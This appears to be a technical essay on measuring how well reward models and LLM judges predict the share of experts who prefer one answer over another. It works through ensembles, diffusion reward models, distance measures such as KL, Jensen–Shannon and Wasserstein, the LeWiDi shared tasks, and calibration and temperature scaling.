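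An ensemble can represent several coherent points of view, which a single score cannot. For example, two members might consistently give higher scores to cautious medical answers, while the rest give higher scores to brief ones. But Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of raters produce the same pairwise shares. So a member with a weight of 0.3 may not correspond to any actual 30% of the experts, even if the ensemble's q is exactly right for every comparison. As with the three ranked answers, the ensemble's votes are also weak evidence of which answer in a larger set the experts would put first.

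### Samples from a diffusion model

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, generate reward scores the way diffusion models generate images, by gradually removing noise. A frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector. A small network, guided by this vector, then turns random noise into a reward in ten steps. They repeat this with new noise to sample 32 rewards per response. The estimate of q is the share of sampled pairs in which A's reward exceeds B's. With 32 independent pairs, a q of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.08, which more samples would reduce.

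The distribution can take almost any shape, including several separate peaks, and has no fixed rating categories. This makes it the most flexible of these designs, but the model can learn how much raters disagreed only if the training data show it. Wang, He and colleagues trained one version of their model on pairs of responses labeled only as preferred and rejected. They gave each pair artificial target rewards one point apart, however divided the raters behind the label had been. The other version learned from ratings of up to 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence.

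The sampling settings also affect the spread. At each step, the network estimates the noise with and without the information about the text, and the published settings multiply the difference between the two estimates by 7. A factor of 1 would produce samples from the distribution the network learned, but with a factor of 7, both the spread of the samples and q may differ from those of the learned distribution. As with ratings, sampling A and B separately also ignores any tendency of the same expert to score both answers high or low.

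### Language models as judges

Developers also ask general language models to compare responses, without adding a layer that outputs a score. They can obtain q from such a judge in at least three ways: by asking it for a number, by reading the probabilities of its answer tokens (the units of text it generates), or by asking it the same question repeatedly and counting the answers.

*Stated probabilities* are the most flexible, since the prompt can name the population and ask for the share of every label, including ties. "What share of cardiologists would prefer A?" is a different question from "How confident are you?", because a judge that expects cardiologists to split 50/50 could correctly report high confidence in that prediction. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) asked for complete distributions in percentages. It also describes a variant in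 which the model writes 30 simulated answers in one reply. In either format, the stated distribution may not match how the model itself would choose.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model gives to each token it could write next. Suppose the judge must answer with a letter, and the probability is 0.42 for "A", 0.18 for "B" and 0.40 for everything else. Then q is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70, because only the probability on the two letters counts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of legal interpretation, also adds up the probabilities of different spellings of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "YES". Token probabilities can in principle represent any share, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* notes that they tend to be much more concentrated on a few answers than human opinion is.

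Token probabilities are least informative when the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that the verdict then only repeats the conclusion of that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so A is better", the judge will give "A" a probability close to 1, even if it would have reached the opposite conclusion on another attempt.

*Repeated sampling* captures this variation, because each attempt produces new reasoning. One asks the judge N times and takes the share of answers for A as q. But the share depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. If a judge answers with a single letter and its q is 0.70 at a temperature of 1, q would be about 0.77 at 0.7, 0.94 at 0.3 and 1.00 at zero. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) drew ten samples at each of these four temperatures. Pooling equal numbers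 of samples from each temperature in the example above would give a q of 0.85. The paper also stresses that random sampling and human disagreement are distinct. Specialists may disagree because they were trained differently, whereas the samples all come from one model.

Li and colleagues applied these methods to the same judge models and found that the error depended on the method. For Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error was lowest for a probability stated after reasoning (0.107) and highest for one stated without reasoning (0.126). For Qwen-2.5-7B, it ranged from 0.157 to 0.192 and was highest with ten repeated samples. The target shares came from another language model playing different personas, so these figures do not show which method best predicts people. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used human labels to compare stated distributions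 with repeated sampling in 120 settings. Stated distributions were better at predicting the spread, while sampling was better at predicting the majority label. Developers who tuned a judge for accuracy by having it vote many times may therefore need a different method to match p.

### Uncertainty about p and predicted disagreement

A q of 0.5 can mean that the model predicts an even split among experts, or that it has too little information to predict which answer they prefer. The first kind of uncertainty is called *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric.

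An ensemble can help separate them if each member predicts a probability. Let q_m be member m's prediction and q̄ the average over members. The variance of a single vote then splits in the same way as it did for experts who judge twice:

q̄(1 − q̄) = average of q_m(1 − q_m) + variance of q_m

The first part is the disagreement that the members predict among experts, and the second is the disagreement between the members themselves. Two invented ensembles with ten members show the difference:

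| Members' predictions | q̄ | Predicted disagreement | Disagreement between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five at 0.05, five at 0.95 | 0.50 | about 0.05 | about 0.20 |

Every member of the second ensemble predicts that experts nearly agree, but the members differ on which answer the experts prefer. A test that uses only q̄ would give both ensembles the same result. If the experts were evenly split, the second ensemble would score well by accident.

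Members of an ensemble can disagree for reasons unrelated to experts. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained reward models identically on the same preference data and found that they disagreed about the same pairs of responses, which it attributes to limited data and randomness in training. It would be a mistake to read the vote share of such an ensemble as a share of experts. Halpern and colleagues trained the members of their ensemble so that their votes would match the raters' shares, but even then a vote of 5 to 3 on an unfamiliar kind of question could reflect a lack of data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) treats disagreement between members as uncertainty about the choice of model if the developer will use only one of them, and as part of the prediction if the developer will use the whole ensemble.

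The decomposition can fail in the other direction too. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that when a type of model is too simple for the task, the errors of an ensemble's members can show up as predicted randomness in the data. For example, the members might be unable to distinguish a correct drug dose from a wrong one. On pairs that differ only in the dose, experts might unanimously prefer A in half the pairs and B in the other half. Every member would then predict a q of 0.5 for each pair, so the members would agree completely on an even split among experts.

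*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the two kinds of uncertainty for a single judge by treating its prediction as a number of imaginary votes. Suppose the judge predicts a share of 0.70 for A, and past data suggest that its prediction is worth five labels. The prediction then counts as 3.5 votes for A and 1.5 for B. If two real experts both choose B, the total is 3.5 to 3.5 and the estimate of p falls to 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Twenty more experts who split evenly would leave the estimate at 0.50 but reduce the standard deviation to about 0.09, so the estimated disagreement among experts stays the same while the uncertainty about p roughly halves.

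To check the method, Lail asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from descriptions that varied in how much they revealed about each die's weighting. The exact probabilities were known, and a few rolls served as labels. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread of outcomes. The model's stated confidence was of little use because it averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when the predictions were almost exact. With no information, the model also predicted equal chances for all three sides, which a reader could mistake for a forecast of maximum disagreement when it reflected only the lack of information.

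The dice experiment used one model and one prompt design, and dice are much simpler than expert opinion. Lail also tried the method on ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, to decide which items most needed further labels. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, because the judge's predictions were nearly equally trustworthy on every item.

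## Distances between predicted and observed distributions

An evaluator needs to measure how far a reward model's predicted share q is from the experts' share p. Researchers use several measures, which can rank the same two reward models in opposite orders. The differences between measures are clearest when p is known exactly, as if every member of the profession had voted, because estimating p from a few raters adds error.

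Suppose again that 70% of specialists prefer answer A, so p is 0.7. One reward model predicts 0.5 and another predicts 0.9. Both are off by 20 percentage points, but the first predicts an even split, while the second predicts a minority of 10% instead of 30%. Only some measures treat these errors as equal.

### Measures that ignore the order of labels

Let p_c be the share of experts who would choose label c, and q_c the predicted share. With two labels, A and B, the expert shares are p and 1 − p.

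*Squared error* is (p − q)², which is 0.04 for both predictions. Doubling the difference between p and q quadruples the error. With more than two labels, squared error is the sum of (p_c − q_c)² over all of them. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) calls this sum the soft Brier score. In the example, the sum is 0.08 for each prediction because it also counts option B. The overconfident 0.9 and the underconfident 0.5 get the same penalty here, although the paper describes the score as particularly sensitive to overconfident predictions.

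*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute differences |p_c − q_c|. With two options it is |p − q|, which is 0.20 for both predictions, so 20% of the specialists would have to change their answer to make either prediction right. *Manhattan distance* is the same sum without halving it, or 0.40.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* depends on the ratio between the true and predicted share of each label:

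KL(p‖q) = Σ p_c log₂(p_c / q_c)

If 70% of experts choose one of two labels and a model predicts a share of q = 0.5 for that label, the KL divergence is 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.5), or 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119 bits. For q = 0.9, it is −0.254 + 0.475 ≈ 0.222 bits, almost twice as much. The second term is large because the minority label's predicted share is only a third of its true share. KL divergence is infinite if a model gives a share of zero to any label that some experts choose.

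*Cross-entropy*, −Σ p_c log₂ q_c, is the soft-label loss from earlier, measured in bits. It equals KL plus the entropy of p, which measures how divided the experts are. For a 70/30 split, that entropy is 0.881 bits, so even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.881 bits. On a fixed set of items, cross-entropy and KL always rank models in the same order because the entropy of p does not depend on the model.

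*Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD)* compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Swapping p and q does not change the result. JSD is always finite, because m is above zero wherever p or q is, and its maximum is 1 bit, when the two distributions have no label in common. The last column of the table adds a reward model that predicts a unanimous vote for A:

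| Measure, with p = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Total variation | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| KL(p‖q), bits | 0.119 | 0.222 | infinite |
| Cross-entropy, bits | 1.000 | 1.103 | infinite |
| JSD, bits | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.169 |

JSD also penalizes the overconfident prediction more, but the penalty is limited. A prediction that gives zero probability to the label chosen by 30% of experts has a JSD of only 0.169 out of a possible 1, so a serious error can produce a JSD that looks small.

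KL and JSD also penalise the same miss more heavily when experts nearly agree. For a miss of ten points, KL is 0.029 bits if p is 0.50 and q is 0.60, but 0.244 bits if p is 0.89 and q is 0.99. That is about eight times as much, and JSD is about five times as much. Squared error and total variation are the same in both cases. I would not call either treatment correct in general. Predicting a minority of 1% when it is really 11% could matter a great deal if the minority is worried about a side effect, but very little if the disagreement is over formatting.

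KL's unbounded penalty can dominate an average. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) compared language models with the votes in ChaosNLI. In one part of that dataset, people choose which of two hypotheses better explains a short story. On that part, ALBERT did better than a baseline that always predicts an even split when scored by a version of JSD (0.22 against 0.32), but far worse by KL (2.96 against 0.41). ALBERT's average KL could only be so high because it sometimes gave almost no probability to answers that people had chosen, which an even split never does. Whether ALBERT beats the baseline therefore depends on how much weight one gives those cases.

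KL also depends on the order of its arguments. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) chose KL(p‖q) over KL(q‖p) because, they said, KL(q‖p) is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most popular label. This is wrong for their own example, where the label shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Putting all the probability on the first label gives a KL(q‖p) of 0.74 bits, while predicting the true shares gives zero. The order matters when the model cannot reproduce p, such as when a Gaussian model is fitted to experts who split into two distinct groups. Minimising KL(p‖q) then tends to produce a wide peak that covers both groups, while minimising KL(q‖p) tends to produce a narrow peak over one of them.

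Researchers use several of these measures both to train models and to test them, as Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues describe in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (2024). This can favour a model that was trained on the measure used to test it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that a model trained on soft labels directly minimises KL, whereas a model trained on hard labels does not. The paper tests both on new items, so the comparison isn't circular, but it also reports a soft Brier score and the correlation between predicted and observed entropy, which neither model optimised.

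### Four numbers under one abbreviation

Published values of JSD are often impossible to compare, because papers differ in two conventions. One is the base of the logarithm: base 2 gives bits and the natural logarithm gives nats, which are smaller by a factor of 0.69. The other is whether to take the square root. The root is the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which mathematicians like because it satisfies the triangle inequality. For p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the four combinations are:

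| | Base 2 | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| Distance (square root) | 0.216 | 0.180 |

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) reports the distance and labels it correctly. Nie and colleagues report the distance but abbreviate it as JSD. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) cites Nie and colleagues for a measure it calls Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, and reports values of about 0.10 on one dataset. With two options and p = 0.7, a value of 0.10 in base 2 would mean a q of about 0.80 if it is a distance, which is a decent prediction, or about 0.96 if it is a divergence, which nearly erases the minority.

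A single paper can report entropy and KL in different units. The KL between a distribution over three labels and a uniform guess is log 3 minus the distribution's entropy. For one part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.80 and an average KL of 0.5457 for the uniform guess. If the entropy is in bits, the KL should be 1.585 − 0.80 = 0.785 bits, or 0.544 nats. The two published figures therefore agree only if the entropy is in bits and the KL is in nats, but the paper's formulas do not state the base of the logarithm.

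Squaring an average distance does not give the average divergence. If two items have distances of 0 and 0.4, the average distance is 0.2, whose square is 0.04, but the average divergence is 0.08. Converting between the two averages requires each item's score, so a paper should state the logarithm base and whether it took the square root of the divergence.

### Labels with an order

All the measures so far treat labels as unrelated categories, which is a poor fit for ratings. Suppose every expert gives a response a 5. A reward model that predicts all 4s is nearly right, and one that predicts all 1s is badly wrong. But both have a JSD of 1 bit, a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL, because neither gives any probability to a 5.

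*Wasserstein distance* takes the order into account. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the minimum "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of raters moved multiplied by how far they move. Moving everyone from 4 to 5 costs 1, and moving everyone from 1 to 5 costs 4. With K ordered labels, one computes it from the cumulative shares:

W = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |P_{K−1} − Q_{K−1}|

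Here P_k is the share of experts who chose label k or lower, and Q_k is the predicted value of that share. For the prediction of all 4s, Q₄ is 1, P₄ is 0, and the other terms are zero, so W is 1. With only two options, one step apart, W is |p − q|, the same as total variation.

The formula counts all steps equally. On a five-point preference scale, moving an expert's label from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" adds the same distance as moving it from "A much better" to "tie", although only the first change reverses the expert's preference. An evaluator who cares about this difference can give more weight to steps that cross the middle.

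Wasserstein distance can also be too low when experts are divided. If half of them say "A much better" and half say "B much better", predicting that everyone reports a tie gives a distance of 2, as does predicting that everyone says "A much better". The two invented professions from earlier, one with indifferent specialists and one with two firm camps, have a distance of zero on every measure when choices are forced. With the full set of labels, their distributions don't overlap, so the JSD between them is 1 bit, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance is 1.8 out of a possible 4, because many of the indifferent specialists are only two steps from either camp.

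### What an average hides

Evaluators usually compute a distance for each item and report the average. Suppose one reward model misses by 10 percentage points on each of 100 comparisons, while another is right on 80 and misses by 50 points on the other 20. Both have an average total variation of 0.10. Their average squared errors are 0.01 and 0.05, respectively, because squaring gives more weight to large misses.

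Items on which experts agree can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose experts are unanimous on 90 comparisons and evenly split on 10. A model that predicts a unanimous vote every time, and picks the right answer on the 90, has an average total variation distance of only 0.05, even though its distance on each of the other 10 is 0.5, the largest possible for an even split. Nie and colleagues therefore grouped items by the entropy of their human labels. Their models' accuracy fell from about 0.9 in the groups with the most agreement to about 0.5 in those with the least, and their distances from the human distribution mostly increased too.

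An average over items is a poor measure of how well a model predicts individual raters. Van der Meer and colleagues trained a model on all available judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Its average Jensen–Shannon score was 0.105 against the full distribution of judgments. Against each rater's own labels, the average was 0.211, and for the worst-served tenth of raters it was 0.479. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a single rater gives each reply one label, and even a perfect prediction of the population's shares won't match it. Comparing groups of raters can still be useful, because if the worst-served tenth of a medical panel all came from one specialty, the average over items might not reveal it.

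Predicted entropy minus observed entropy is positive when a model predicts too much disagreement and negative when it predicts too little. These errors can cancel out across items, so *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) takes the absolute value for each item before averaging. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a 70 to 30 split from a 30 to 70 split, so a model could match the amount of disagreement perfectly while always predicting the wrong majority.

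The same limitation applies to the correlation between predicted and observed entropy, which Singh and colleagues report alongside KL. In their tests on ChaosNLI, training on soft labels instead of majority labels raised this correlation from 0.130 to 0.284 and reduced KL from 0.367 to 0.319. The higher correlation means that the model's uncertainty followed human disagreement somewhat better, though still weakly. Only the lower KL shows that the predicted shares were also closer to the observed ones.

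Comparing *pooled* frequencies is a much weaker test than averaging distances over items. Here one adds up the labels over the whole dataset before computing a single distance. Suppose experts unanimously prefer A on 50 comparisons and unanimously prefer B on 50 others. The pooled share for A is 50%. Three very different reward models reproduce it:

| Prediction | Pooled total variation | Average total variation per item |
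|---|---|---|
| The experts' answer every time | 0 | 0 |
| An even split every time | 0 | 0.5 |
| The opposite answer every time | 0 | 1 |

When every item has equal weight, the pooled value of squared error, total variation, KL, JSD or Wasserstein distance is at most the average of the per-item values. A large pooled distance is therefore evidence of a mismatch, but a small one doesn't show that the distributions match on individual items. For preference comparisons, the pooled distance is nearly meaningless because the choice of which response to call A is usually arbitrary. If a developer assigns the letters at random, about half of all votes go to A regardless of what the experts prefer. Pooling is more informative for ratings, where it can at least show that a model gives too many 5s.

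### Why the shared tasks changed their metrics

The most visible debate about these measures has been in Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi), a series of competitions in which teams predict the distribution of people's labels. The labelers are mostly non-experts judging, for example, whether a text is offensive or ironic, but the measurement problem is the same as for reward models.

The first edition of the SemEval task, in 2021, used micro F1, a measure similar to accuracy, to score how well a system predicted the single "gold" label, and cross-entropy to score how close its predictions came to the distribution of annotators' labels. The second edition covered misogyny, hate speech and other abusive or offensive language. Its organisers made cross-entropy the main score and kept F1 only as extra information because they could not assume that a true label existed for such subjective judgments,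 as Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues explain in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023).

The 2023 results show both of cross-entropy's drawbacks. A baseline that always predicted the most common class with certainty scored 8.908 on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets labelled for sexism. Predicting 50/50 for every tweet would have scored 0.693 in nats. The baseline's score should have been infinite, because raters often chose the class it had given zero probability. The scoring program presumably replaced zero with a tiny number, and if so, the 8.908 depends on which number it used.

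The other drawback is that the best possible score depends on how much the raters disagree. The best teams scored 0.185 on ConvAbuse, a set of conversations with chatbots, and 0.472 on MD-Agreement, a set of tweets. Raters were unanimous on 86% of the first dataset and 42% of the second. If the test items resemble the rest, a perfect prediction would score at most 0.10 on ConvAbuse and roughly 0.34 on MD-Agreement. Disagreement among raters therefore explains most of the gap between 0.185 and 0.472.

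For the 2025 edition, the organisers dropped cross-entropy. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, cite a 2024 assessment by Rizzi and colleagues, which found that cross-entropy had several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distance were more suitable for two labels. The same assessment warned that none of the measures it analysed allowed fair comparisons with more than two classes. The edition also introduced rating scales, which called for a measure that respects order. The organisers chose Manhattan distance for unordered labels and Wasserstein distance for ratings:

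| Dataset | Labels | Measure | Best score | Most-frequent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in replies | Yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 |
| VariErr | Three, and a rater may choose several | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrases | −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 |

The baseline predicts the most frequent distribution in the training data for every item. With two labels, the average error in either label's predicted share is half the Manhattan distance. The top-ranked system's predicted share for irony was therefore off by an average of about 21 percentage points, only about 5 points better than the baseline's 26.

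VariErr raters could choose more than one of the three labels, so the labels' shares need not add up to 1, and a single distribution over them would not describe the data. Each label therefore has its own yes-or-no distribution. Averaging the three labels' distances gives partial credit to a system that gets only some of the labels right.

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit of Wasserstein distance depends on the scale, so its values are not comparable across datasets. The best score for sarcasm looks better than the best score for paraphrases, but the sarcasm scale spans five steps and the paraphrase scale ten. Dividing each score by its number of steps gives 0.149 for sarcasm and 0.098 for paraphrases, which reverses the order. The improvement over the baseline was also larger for paraphrases (70%) than for sarcasm (36%). Reporting the distance as a fraction of the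 scale, together with a constant baseline, would avoid most such misreadings.

The 2025 edition had a second task, in which teams predicted each rater's own label. The organisers scored predictions of unordered labels by error rate and predictions of ratings by average absolute error divided by the range of the scale. The three highest-ranked teams overall built their predicted distributions from these individual predictions. This is an alternative to predicting the distribution directly for an expert panel whose members label many items. All the raters in the test sets had also appeared in the training data, so the results do not show whether the approach works for new raters.

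The choice of metric can affect how teams build their systems. The PromotionGo team trained its system to minimise absolute differences, to match the Manhattan distance used in scoring, and tied for first place on irony. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* warns that a model that leads under one set of metrics may not lead under another. Rankings of reward models call for the same caution, especially when a developer trained one of the models on the ranking metric.

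### Choosing a measure

Researchers have not settled on a standard metric. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compared six metrics on six datasets. It says that it is still unclear which metrics work best in which settings, and it proposes new ones based on fuzzy set theory. The choices below follow from the properties above and assume that p is known. Some of them change when each item has only one or two raters, because total variation can then favour predictions that are too extreme.

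| Label scale | Main measure | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, A or B | Squared error, or total variation for a miss in percentage points | KL, if erasing a minority is worse than overstating it |
| Several unordered labels, such as reasons for rejecting an answer | Total variation, or JSD with its base and root stated | KL, with the treatment of zeros stated |
| Ordered preferences, such as "A much better" to "B much better" | Wasserstein distance divided by the number of steps | JSD, to detect two camps that a model predicts as ties |
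| Ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Wasserstein distance divided by the range of the scale | Results grouped by how much the experts disagree |
| An ordered scale plus "I don't know" | Wasserstein distance among those who gave a rating | The difference between the predicted and true share of "I don't know" |
| Several labels allowed per rater | Total variation for each label separately, then averaged | The score for each label |

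## Calibration compared with matching each comparison

All the measures so far need the experts' share p for each comparison, which few datasets can supply. Calibration can be tested with only one label per comparison, which makes it attractive for expert data. A reward model is *calibrated* if, among all the comparisons for which it predicts that a share q of experts favour A, a share q of the expert labels favour A. If a calibrated model predicts 0.7 for 1,000 comparisons and one specialist judges each of them, about 700 labels should be A. But the test pools comparisons, so a model can pass it without being close to p on any of them.

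### How to compute expected calibration error

A reward model rarely gives exactly the same q to many comparisons, so evaluators group similar predictions. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which takes four steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five bins of width 0.2.
2. Put each comparison into the bin that contains its q.
3. In each bin, take the difference between the average q and the share of labels that favour A, ignoring the sign.
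4. Average these gaps, weighting each by the number of comparisons in its bin.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 comparisons:

| Bin | Comparisons | Average q | Share of labels for A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 200 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 150 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 |

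The weighted average of the gaps is 0.055. The table is more informative because it shows that the predictions are too extreme at both ends.

Binning can hide errors that cancel out within a bin. Suppose half the comparisons in the fourth bin have a q of 0.62 and a true share of 0.72, and the other half have a q of 0.78 and a true share of 0.68. Both q and the true share average 0.70, so the gap is zero. Small bins, on the other hand, can make even a perfect model seem miscalibrated. With 25 comparisons in a bin and a true share of 0.7, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07.

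With more than two labels, evaluators often check only the label the model gives the highest probability. This is called confidence calibration, and *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes it as popular in language research. If the highest probability is 0.9 on each of 100 items, the top label should be correct on 90 of them.

Two stricter versions of calibration cover all the labels. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a weather example. The forecast probabilities of sun, rain and snow are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on half the days, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 40% in the second. Rain therefore follows 30% of all the 0.3 rain forecasts, which satisfies *weak* calibration for rain. *Strong* calibration requires the frequencies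 of sun, rain and snow to match the whole forecast within each group of days, and they don't in either group. Similarly, a model could predict the right share of ties in graded expert labels on average, but the wrong share for each kind of comparison.

### Calibrated on average, wrong every time

Suppose 90% of specialists prefer the shorter answer on half the comparisons, and 50% prefer it on the other half. A reward model that always predicts a 0.7 probability for the shorter answer is perfectly calibrated, because specialists choose that answer in 70% of all judgments. Yet it is off by 20 percentage points on every comparison, which gives it an item-level squared error of 0.04.

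With randomly assigned letters, a model doesn't even need to read the answers, because always predicting 0.5 is calibrated whatever the experts think.

If q equals p on every comparison, the model is calibrated against the experts' labels. An ECE too large to be due to chance therefore means that q differs from p on some comparisons, but a small ECE does not show that they are equal on all of them.

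### What the Brier score adds

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between q and a label that is 1 for A and 0 for B. If a randomly drawn expert supplies each label, its expected value is the sum of three parts:

Brier score = average of (q − c)² + average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the average p among comparisons with the same q. The first part is the calibration error, squared rather than taken as an absolute value, as it is in ECE. The second part measures how much p varies among comparisons with the same q. The third part comes from disagreement among the experts, which no prediction can remove. The first two parts add up to the item-level squared error.

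Forecasters usually describe the second part in terms of *resolution*, which is the variance of c. A model has high resolution if experts answer differently when its predictions differ. Resolution and the second part add up to the variance of p across comparisons, so the second part shrinks as resolution increases.

The table applies the formula to the comparisons with a p of 0.9 or 0.5:

| Prediction where p = 0.9 | Prediction where p = 0.5 | Calibration error | Unresolved differences | Irreducible part | Brier score |
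|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The second model's probabilities are too extreme, and its ECE is 0.095, while the first model's is zero. Yet the second model is much closer to the specialists, with an item-level squared error of 0.009 instead of 0.040. A developer who chose by ECE would wrongly pick the first model.

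One label per comparison is enough to estimate the Brier score and the calibration error, but not to separate the other two parts. For example, a perfect model would get the same score as the first model, 0.210, if p were 0.7 on every comparison. Comparing two models is easier because the irreducible part is the same for both, so the difference between 0.210 and 0.179 equals the difference between the models' item-level squared errors.

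### Majority labels reward overconfidence

Calibration against soft labels compares the average q in each bin with the average vote share. Single labels from randomly drawn experts give the same result on average, but with more noise. Majority labels distort the target, as they do in training, and adding raters moves it further from p. When p is 0.7, a calibrated model has to predict about 0.90 with a panel of ten, and 1 with a very large panel.

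Baan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the SNLI portion of ChaosNLI. They built an "oracle" that predicts the exact shares of the 100 votes on each item. Its top label always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1. Its ECE was 0.25, because the average share of the most popular label is only 0.75. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned in the standard way, had an accuracy of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.14. RoBERTa therefore had a better ECE than the oracle, even though it missed the majority label on a quarter of the items and the oracle reproduced every distribution. A variant of ECE that checks each label separately also gave RoBERTa the lower error, at 10% compared with 16% for the oracle.

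The gap would be smaller on ordinary data, since ChaosNLI includes only items on which at most three of the original five raters agreed. Calibration against the majority is also a legitimate way to measure how often the model's top choice matches the majority's. It is the wrong test only for someone who wants to read q as a share of experts.

As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose three measures that compare the model with the votes on each item:

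- *DistCE* is the total variation between the predicted and observed distributions.
- *EntCE* is the predicted entropy minus the observed entropy.
- *RankCS* is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order of popularity as the raters do.

RankCS is of little use for comparisons, because with two options it is the same as accuracy against the majority. DistCE is an existing distance renamed, but the paper gives valuable advice to look at its whole distribution across items, not only the average. The paper also calls DistCE a proper scoring rule, which is wrong when each item has one label. If experts choose an option with probability 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.42 from a single label, while a prediction of 1 has an expected distance of 0.30.

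### Temperature scaling can fix ECE and little else

The rescaling constant in temperature scaling is usually written as a temperature T that divides all the scores, so a T above 1 pulls every prediction towards an even split. With a T of 2, a score difference of 4.60 becomes 2.30, and q falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The method takes little compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, so developers often use it to reduce ECE.

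Baan and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa with a T of 2, which they chose on the test set itself to show the method at its best:

| Measure | RoBERTa | After temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE against the majority | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average DistCE | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

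The scaled model looks almost perfect by ECE, but its DistCE shows that, on average, 22% of the raters would still have to change their label for its prediction to be right. Scaling reduced the number of very large errors, but also the number of predictions that were almost exactly right. The average EntCE went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from predicting too little disagreement to predicting too much. A single constant can hardly do better, because it moves every prediction in the same direction, while some items need more spread and others less.

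For comparison, Baan and colleagues built two human predictors, each from 20 of an item's 100 votes. The total variation distance between the two predictors' error distributions was 0.022. The distance between the first human predictor's error distribution and RoBERTa's was 0.500 before scaling and 0.454 after. The 20 votes were among the 100 used as the target, which makes the human predictors look slightly better than they should, but probably not by enough to explain a difference this large.

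Temperature scaling can even worsen the match with raters. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) uses Reddit comments that three to five raters had labelled with 28 emotion categories. For the proposed model, a temperature T of about 2 reduced ECE against the majority label from 0.193 to 0.079, but JSD between the model's and raters' distributions rose from 0.490 to 0.528 bits.

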